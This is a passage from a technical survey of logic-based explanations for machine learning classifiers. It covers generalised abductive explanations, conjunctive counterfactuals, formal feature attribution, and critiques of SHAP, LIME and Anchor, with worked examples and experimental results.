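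Each explanation covers 16% of possible applicants, and neither range can grow, but requiring at least 5 for both scores would cover 25%.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes two improvements. The first, Onestep, replaces the small steps with optimisation. To lower the income limit, the program uses a solver to find the highest income below 8 at which a refusal is possible, then sets the limit just above it. Each feature needs two solver calls, one per limit.

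The second method, Twostep, widens each feature's range only part of the way, then goes through the features again and widens the ranges fully. In the loan example, if the first pass goes halfway, the final limits are 3.5 for income and 6.5 for savings, and the resulting ranges cover about 23% of applicants.

The experiments compared the two methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small ReLU networks. The largest average gain in coverage was 72.6%, for a network trained on data about types of glass, where the average explanation went from covering 1.46 of the 214 records to 2.52. On banknote data, the average for networks rose from 25 to 34 of the 1,372 records. For networks on the five datasets with 13 or more features, explanations from either method covered hardly any records besides the one they explained. Twostep took up to two and a half times as long.

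### The most general explanation

Even a good order only widens one particular AXp, and another AXp may cover more. The virginica flower (6.5, 3.0, 5.5, 1.8) has two AXps, which widen to

- petal length at least 4.75 and sepal width at least 2.95
- petal length at least 4.75 and petal width at least 1.7.

Izza and colleagues measure an explanation's coverage by multiplying the shares of each feature's domain that it allows. In the iris data, petal lengths run from 1.0 to 6.9, sepal widths from 2.0 to 4.4 and petal widths from 0.1 to 2.5. The conditions allow 36% of the domain for petal length, 60% for sepal width and 33% for petal width. The explanation with petal length and sepal width therefore covers 22% of the possible flowers and is more general than the one with petal length and petal width, which covers 12%.

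The program can find the region with the greatest coverage that passes the entailment check without listing every AXp. It uses the same loop as for a smallest AXp, but each proposal is a range for every feature. One solver proposes the region with the greatest coverage that contains v and excludes every counterexample found so far. If that region fails the entailment check, at least one range in each later proposal must exclude the new counterexample. The proposing solver can only maximise sums, so it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares instead of their product.

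For the setosa flower, the first proposal allows every input. If the check returns a flower with a petal length of 2.7, the next proposal has to stop at 2.45, and it passes. If the check returns a flower with a petal length of 5, the next proposal stops at 4.85, and the program may need three more counterexamples to get down to 2.45. As in the search for a smallest AXp, the first proposal to pass is the best possible.

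This search can return a more general guarantee than the paper's definition of an inflated AXp allows. Suppose two features range from 0 to 1, and the class is c if both are at most 0.9 or if x₁ is at most 0.2. For the input (0.1, 0.1), the only AXp is {1}, which widens to x₁ ≤ 0.2 and covers 20% of the input space. The search instead returns the region where both features are at most 0.9, which covers 81%. This region is not an inflated AXp under the definition because {1, 2} is not an AXp.

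The researchers tested 12 datasets with 25 instances each. The table compares average coverage for six of them.

| Dataset | Forest: inflated | Forest: most general | Boosted trees: inflated | Boosted trees: most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 2.6% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| banknote | 11.8% | 24.1% | 18.2% | 21.3% |
| bupa | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
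| iris | 9.7% | 9.9% | 20.6% | 22.3% |
| wine | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 14.0% |

For forests, ordinary inflation took less than a second on average for every dataset. Finding the most general explanation took about 33 seconds on average, and 196 seconds on the wine data. These times are for the MILP solver Gurobi, which finished all 300 forest instances. The MaxSAT solver RC2, given essentially the same formulation, reached the 15-minute limit on 34 of them. RC2 handles the true/false structure of tree ensembles well, but MILP solvers seem better suited to choosing the widest region.

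Coverage also includes inputs that cannot occur. Izza and colleagues offer an alternative that measures each range by the share of training records within it, but it still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent, even though long iris petals, for example, are usually also wide.

### What to change and what to keep

People who ask how to change a decision usually want a counterfactual, such as "if your income were higher, you would get the loan". Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five notions of counterfactual in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. Ignatiev and colleagues examine two kinds in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

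The closest-world counterfactual comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if, of the worlds where A is true, B is true in all those closest to ours. Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini applied this to classifiers in 2023, treating inputs as worlds and measuring distance by the number of changed features. The explanation then describes all the closest inputs that belong to another class.

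In the eight-row example, where class 1 requires (x₁ and x₂) or x₃, the inputs of class 1 closest to (1, 0, 0) are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the explanation is "x₂ or x₃". Finding such an explanation can take a lot of computation because there may be exponentially many closest inputs, or infinitely many if features take real values.

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a conjunctive counterfactual instead, which needs only one witness. It has three parts:

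- a CXp Y, the features to change
- a witness w, which supplies their new values
- a support S, the features to keep at their values in v.

If q is the class of w, the guarantee is

for all x: if xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = q.

The remaining features can take any value. S could always contain every feature outside Y, but the guarantee would then cover only w. A small support is more useful, and an AXp of the witness provides one.

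### Why an AXp of the witness is enough

Let Y be a CXp for v with witness w of class q. Then every AXp of w contains all of Y.

Suppose that some AXp A of w lacks a feature of Y. Build an input u with w's values on A and v's values everywhere else. Since u agrees with w on A, it has class q. Since w differs from v only on Y, u differs from v only on features that are in both A and Y. Those features therefore form a weak CXp for v. But A lacks a feature of Y, so they form a smaller set than Y, which is impossible because Y is a CXp. ∎

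Ignatiev and colleagues state only that at least one AXp of w contains Y, but their argument works for all of them.

Let A be any AXp of w, and let S be the features of A that are not in Y. The inputs w and v have the same values outside Y. An input with w's values on Y and v's values on S therefore agrees with w on all of A, so it has class q.

To compute the three parts, a program first finds a CXp by deletion and keeps the witness. It then finds an AXp of the witness by deletion, skipping the features in Y because they have to stay. With m features, the two steps take at most 2m − |Y| checks in total.

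In the eight-row example, the CXps {2} and {3} look equally good, but their supports differ:

| CXp | Witness | AXp of the witness | Support | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | (1, 1, 0) | {1, 2} | {1} | x₂ = 1 gives class 1 if x₁ stays at 1 |
| {3} | (1, 0, 1) | {3} | none | x₃ = 1 gives class 1 whatever the other values |

For the setosa flower, petal length is a CXp, and changing it to 5 makes the model predict virginica. The only AXp of this witness is {petal length, sepal width}, so the sepal width must also stay at 3.5 to guarantee virginica. With narrower sepals, the model would predict versicolor. If the goal is only to guarantee a species other than setosa, a petal length of 5 is enough by itself and the support is empty.

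### The experiment on 3,755 decisions

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. They reused the XGBoost models and the MaxSAT encoding from 2022. They also trained ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and encoded them for Gurobi. For each kind of model, they explained up to 200 decisions per dataset (3,755 across all datasets), with a limit of five minutes per explanation. The table gives averages, with medians in brackets.

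| | Boosted trees: features | Boosted trees: seconds | Networks: features | Networks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 9.0 (8) | 1.53 (0.27) | 19.7 (15) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| CXp | 2.0 (1) | 0.78 (0.18) | 2.1 (1) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Counterfactual: to change | 2.0 (1) | 2.10 (0.50) in all | 2.1 (1) | 0.31 (0.08) in all |
| Counterfactual: to keep | 8.2 (7) | | 20.6 (17) | |

All of these runs finished. A conjunctive counterfactual takes about as long as a CXp and an AXp together, as one would expect.

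The closest-world alternative was much slower. The researchers tried it only on the boosted trees, where thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals. It timed out on 428 of the 3,755 decisions. With each timeout counted as 300 seconds, the average time was 51.9 seconds and the median was 2.2 seconds. The runs that finished found between 1 and 17,697 closest inputs, with a median of 19.

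The conjunctive guarantee added more for boosted trees than for networks. For boosted trees, 58% of the features were free to vary on average, or 49% when counting only features the model uses. For networks, only 17% were free, and 22% of the counterfactuals covered only the witness.

One reason is that a solver may return a witness that barely belongs to the new class, so almost any further change can undo it. The researchers therefore added an optional MILP call that chooses the values of the features in Y that give the new class the largest possible lead. This raised the free share to 22% and halved the proportion that covered only the witness, to 12%, but on the shuttle dataset that proportion was still 66%. A larger lead may also require a larger change, which is a drawback for someone who has to carry it out.

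### Comparison with methods that return one input

The researchers also ran three popular methods that each return a single input of another class. DiCE samples random changes and tries to simplify the result. Growing Spheres samples inputs in rings at increasing distances from the instance. The method of Sandra Wachter and colleagues uses numerical optimisation to find a nearby input with the desired class. The table shows how often each method found a valid input, how many features it changed on average, and how often the CXp was no larger.

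| Model | Method | Valid inputs | Features changed | CXp no larger | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 1.97 | | 2.10 |
| | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 87.2% | 0.48 |
| | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 95.3% | 5.52 |
| | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.59 | 100% | 41.13 |
| Networks | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.06 | | 0.31 |
| | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 79.9% | 0.41 |
| | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 97.2% | 27.55 |
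| | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.12 | 99.7% | 4.16 |

DiCE was over four times as fast as the conjunctive method on boosted trees, even though its times include a separate search for each possible new class, while the conjunctive method accepted any new class. On networks, DiCE was faster on average than the other two sampling and optimisation methods, but slightly slower than the conjunctive method.

DiCE sometimes changed fewer features as well. On promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, it changed 4.2 features on average for the network, compared with 6.1 for the CXp. This can happen because the program does not look for a smallest CXp. The comparison with Wachter's method is less informative because that method minimises the total size of the changes instead of the number of features changed, and a person may find ten small changes easier to make than one drastic change.

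Computing an AXp can also extend the guarantee of an input found by another method. Doing this for DiCE's inputs left almost as many features free as the conjunctive method did, and on boosted trees it took slightly less time, 1.80 seconds on average. But the AXp omitted at least one of the features DiCE had changed for 23% of its inputs on boosted trees and 9% on networks. With Wachter's method, this happened for 99% of inputs on boosted trees and 83% on networks.

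Ignatiev and colleagues treat these omissions as a practical drawback, but they also show which changes are unnecessary. By the argument in the proof above, if the AXp omits a changed feature, that feature can go back to its original value and the new class is still guaranteed.

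## Scoring features by counting explanations, and checking SHAP, LIME and Anchor

The average German credit decision in the 2020 experiment had 59 AXps, so a program that shows only one of them may give a poor idea of which features matter. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed a score that uses them all. The formal feature attribution of a feature is the share of AXps that contain it:

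score of i = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of AXps).

In the three-rule decision list, the AXps for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) are {3} and {1, 2}. Features 1, 2 and 3 each appear in one of the two, so each scores one half. Features 4 and 5 appear in neither, so they score zero, and any feature with that score is called irrelevant. A score of 1 means that every AXp contains the feature, so, by duality, changing that feature alone can change the class.

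The equal scores don't show that feature 3 is enough by itself, while features 1 and 2 are enough only together. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, in which an AXp with k features contributes 1/k to each of them. Feature 3 then scores 1/2, and features 1 and 2 score 1/4 each. In their experiments, the two versions gave almost identical results after rescaling.

### Why counting is hard

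CXps are easier to list than AXps, but Yu, Farr and colleagues (2024) proved in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing the scores from a list of CXps alone is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two features. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a SAT formula, which is generally much harder than finding one.

If every CXp has two features, we can draw the features as points and the CXps as lines between them. An AXp is then a minimal set of points that touches every line, and counting such sets is known to be #P-complete. It remains to show that a method for computing scores can also be used to count these sets.

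The decision list illustrates how. Its CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which give two AXps. Add a new feature 6 and join it to each of the others with the CXps {1, 6}, {2, 6} and {3, 6}. An AXp without feature 6 must now contain all of 1, 2 and 3. An AXp with feature 6 contains one of the old AXps as well, so the new AXps are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 6} and {1, 2, 6}. Feature 6 is in two of the three. In general, if there were N AXps before, the new feature scores p = N/(N + 1), and the score reveals the count:

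N = p/(1 − p).

Yu and colleagues use a larger construction that miscounts some of the sets, but this simpler one proves the same theorem.

### Approximating the scores

A program can approximate the scores by stopping the MARCO enumeration algorithm early. The early approximations are better if MARCO proposes CXps instead of AXps. Each failed proposal then yields a new AXp that shares no feature with the proposal, and AXps found this way tend to be more varied than successive AXp proposals.

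In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested this on boosted trees that classify images of 10 × 10 pixels, small enough to list every AXp. They used Kendall's tau to compare the approximate ranking of the pixels with the exact one. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Dataset | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 1 or 3 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
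| digits, 1 or 7 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

For 1 or 3, the average error per pixel fell from 0.057 after ten seconds to 0.027 after 20 minutes. For full-size images, the researchers could compare the scores only with those from a two-hour run of the same program, which may not have been close to the exact values.

Proposing CXps becomes inefficient once the program finds many CXps for each new AXp. The 2024 program therefore switches to proposing AXps. It looks at the last 50 explanations of each kind and switches when the AXps are on average at least twice as long as the CXps, or when a new CXp's length differs from the average by at most one feature. It keeps everything the solver has learned.

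The table shows the average number of seconds needed to find every AXp, for 15 instances per dataset. The Sarcasm dataset contains news headlines, and the Disaster dataset contains tweets.

| Dataset | Proposing AXps | Proposing CXps | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 1 or 3 | 9,351 | 14,787 | 9,971 |
| digits, 1 or 7 | 2,844 | 7,412 | 2,959 |
| chest X-rays | 1,972 | 8,344 | 2,016 |
| Sarcasm | 670 | 33,391 | 975 |
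| Disaster | 1,439 | 32,625 | 1,626 |

The program switched from proposing CXps to proposing AXps after 107 seconds on average. Proposing CXps gave more accurate scores only for about the first 2% of the longest run, so the program gets most of that early advantage and finishes almost as soon as one that proposes AXps throughout. On Sarcasm, proposing AXps gave better rankings from the start, and switching only added time.

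### What LIME, SHAP and Anchor compute

LIME samples inputs near the instance, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for them, and reports each coefficient as the importance of its feature. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists the instability caused by random sampling among LIME's drawbacks.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are features. Let E(S) be the classifier's average output over inputs that agree with the instance on the features in S. We fix the features one at a time in a random order, and the Shapley value of feature i is the average change when its turn comes:

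E(S with i added) − E(S), averaged over all orders,

where S is the set of features that came before i. Exact values usually take too long to compute, so the tool approximates them.

Anchor returns a rule, such as "if education is Bachelors and hours are at most 40, then low income". It samples values for the other features and looks for a rule under which the class almost always stays the same.

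### Anchor's rules and their counterexamples

Anchor's definition says that changes to the features outside the rule do not matter. Taken literally, that makes the rule a weak AXp, which one entailment check can confirm or refute. Marques-Silva reports the results of such checks on boosted trees:

| Dataset | Has a counterexample | Sufficient, with features to spare | AXp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
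| Adult | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Compas | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| German | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Lending may do well because its AXps are short. AXps are much longer on the German data, so a short rule is unlikely to be sufficient there. The researchers got similar results when they treated the top features from LIME and SHAP as rules.

A single counterexample puts a rule in the left-hand column, even if the counterexample describes a person who could not exist. Marques-Silva acknowledges this, and says that later tests with constraints on possible inputs were less negative on average. A rule that holds for 99% of realistic inputs would still be useful, but Marques-Silva also cites experiments that counted the exceptions and found a significant chance of a wrong prediction. The table is strong evidence against reading Anchor's rules as guarantees,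 but it doesn't measure how often they mislead people about real cases.

### SHAP's pixels and the smallest CXps

Ignatiev and colleagues reported results more favourable to SHAP in 2020. They applied it to the boosted trees that distinguished real handwritten digits from generated ones with 80% accuracy on test images. They also listed up to 2,000 CXps per image, starting with the smallest.

SHAP highlighted pixels in the middle of a real 6 and at its edges, but didn't show why the edges mattered. The CXps showed that many of the edge pixels, as mentioned earlier, could each turn "real" into "fake" alone, while the important pixels in the middle mostly had to change in pairs.

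A second model, with 50 trees of depth three, distinguished 3s from 5s with 97% accuracy. SHAP marked a band of pixels across the upper middle of a 5. Most of these pixels were again CXps by themselves, so each of those has a formal attribution of 1.

To measure the agreement, the researchers compared the pixels in an image's 100 smallest CXps with the same number of top SHAP pixels, for 100 images per model.

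| Model | Pixels in the smallest CXps | Also among SHAP's top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| real or generated | 60 | 40% |
| 3 or 5 | 38 | 60% |

Two random selections from all 784 pixels would overlap by only 8% and 5%. These baselines are slightly too low, because the trees never test some pixels and neither method would select those. But the model for 3s and 5s can test up to 350 pixels, and random selections from 350 would still overlap by only 11%. SHAP's overlap with the CXps is clearly above chance, although SHAP missed about half of the pixels they identified.

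### A feature with a SHAP score and no AXp

The agreement with formal feature attribution is much weaker. On 11 tabular datasets, Yu and colleagues found average Kendall's tau values between −0.39 and 0.27 for SHAP, and between −0.36 and 0.22 for LIME. On the small images, SHAP scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.24, about as good as ten seconds of AXp enumeration for the digits but much worse for the X-rays. LIME scored below zero on all three. Both tools took less than a second per image.

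In one of their examples, a model adds up the scores from three trees and predicts an income of at least $50,000 if the total is positive. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who is not in a family and works at most 40 hours a week, the total is −0.4073, so the model predicts a lower income. The AXps are {education, hours} and {education, status}, so education scores 1, while hours and status score 0.5. Unlike these scores, LIME and SHAP also give weight to relationship, which is in neither AXp.

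Relationship affects the total even though it is irrelevant to the guarantee. If this man were recorded as someone's child instead of "not in family", his total would fall to −0.8463. But "not in family" already gives the highest score that relationship can contribute, so no other value could help raise the total above zero.

A table from Marques-Silva's 2023 paper gives a more extreme case, small enough to calculate exactly. The classifier has four yes/no features and predicts class 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and class 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), with class 0. Changing any one of the first three features gives class 1, so the CXps are {1}, {2} and {3}. The only AXp is {1, 2, 3}, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

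For its Shapley value, we need the average class before and after fixing x₄ = 1. By symmetry, this depends only on how many of the other three features come before it:

| Other features already fixed | x₄ free | x₄ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, all four rows are equally likely, so the Shapley value of feature 4 is 11/64, or about 0.17. The four Shapley values must add up to the total change in the average, from 3/16 to 0. The other three features therefore share −23/64 equally, about −0.12 each. Feature 4 has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

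### Average influence or sufficiency?

A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values measure a feature's average influence on the output, and that a high value does not imply the feature is needed to guarantee the decision. Fixing x₄ = 1 doubles the average output unless the other three features are all already fixed, so its positive value correctly reflects a push towards class 1. The critics' term "misleading" also assumes their own standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses it for any scores that assign a nonzero value to an irrelevant feature or zero to a relevant one.

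This reply is less comfortable when an important feature gets zero. Another of their examples is a model with two yes/no features that outputs a number:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂. Yet the Shapley value of feature 1 is zero and that of feature 2 is 0.25. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but fixing it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out. The zero is correct as an average of changes, but users of importance scores are likely to misread it as "no influence".

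*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalises this example so that the irrelevant feature can have any value except zero, while the relevant one stays at zero. The 2026 paper adds continuous models with the same flaw, so the flaw doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. These cases prove that the problem can occur, but the researchers built them for that purpose, so they do not show how common it is in trained models.

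The 2026 paper also quotes a defence of SHAP based on its use in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they call for reassessing the most significant conclusions drawn from SHAP. They are right about popularity, but discoveries made with SHAP and later confirmed by other evidence would count in its favour.

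### Shapley values without the averages

In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues traced the flaws to the use of average outputs, not to Shapley values themselves, and proposed replacing E(S) with a function that is 1 if S is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it to a set of fixed features makes that set guarantee the prediction, so irrelevant features score zero and relevant ones score above zero. The new scores also work for classes without a numerical order, for which an average has no clear meaning.

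Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these values from random orders. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. The researchers gave nuSHAP and SHAP the same samples and scored the agreement between their top five features from 0 to 1, with the most weight on the highest ranks. The average was 0.84 for decision trees on iris data, 0.70 for decision trees on another dataset, 0.05 for boosted trees on an insurance dataset, and 0.00 for a network on MNIST digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which does not fit the decision-tree results. The MNIST result should also be interpreted cautiously, because a few pixels can be sufficient on a small sample without being sufficient for all images.

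Two other papers from 2025 build on this criticism. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* bases scores on AXps and CXps. It also adds the Banzhaf index, which weights every set of other features equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every ordering equally. *Shapley Revisited*, which is about explaining the answers to database queries, suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible replacements for the one SHAP uses.

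### Counting AXps is also a choice

If SHAP is wrong whenever it disagrees with formal feature attribution, the share of AXps must be the right measure of importance. Yu and colleagues make their case conditional on accepting that measure. Game theory offers several others. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) studies three: the Holler–Packel index, which counts the AXps that contain a feature, the Deegan–Packel index, which weights them by length, and responsibility, which depends only on the smallest AXp that contains the feature. Here are the scores for the three-rule decision list, with minus counted as 1 and plus as 0:

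| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AXps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share weighted by length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Responsibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value, average output | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value, sufficiency | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Banzhaf index, sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

All six measures give features 4 and 5 a score of zero, and SHAP's averages cause no problems in this example. Every measure except the share of AXps ranks feature 3 first.

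Counting AXps can even rank a less important feature first. Suppose a classifier with 12 yes/no features gives class 1 if x₁ is true, or if x₂ and at least one of x₃ to x₁₂ are true. When all 12 are true, the AXps are {1} and the ten pairs {2, 3} to {2, 12}. Feature 2 is in ten of the 11 AXps and scores 0.91, while feature 1 scores only 0.09, even though it guarantees the class by itself. Weighting by length still leaves feature 2 ahead, by 0.45 to 0.09, but the Shapley value based on sufficiency puts feature 1 first, by 0.51 to 0.42. Marques-Silva and colleagues warned in 2025 that alternatives to Shapley values, including scores that count AXps, can give unsatisfactory results.

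Every score based on AXps also depends on impossible inputs, because the AXps themselves do. For one African-American defendant in the Compas data, formal feature attribution ranked "not Asian" as the most important feature. The data have a separate yes/no column for each ethnic group, so "not Asian" may appear in the AXps only to exclude inputs that record a person as both African-American and Asian. LIME also ranked this feature first, while SHAP gave it very little weight.
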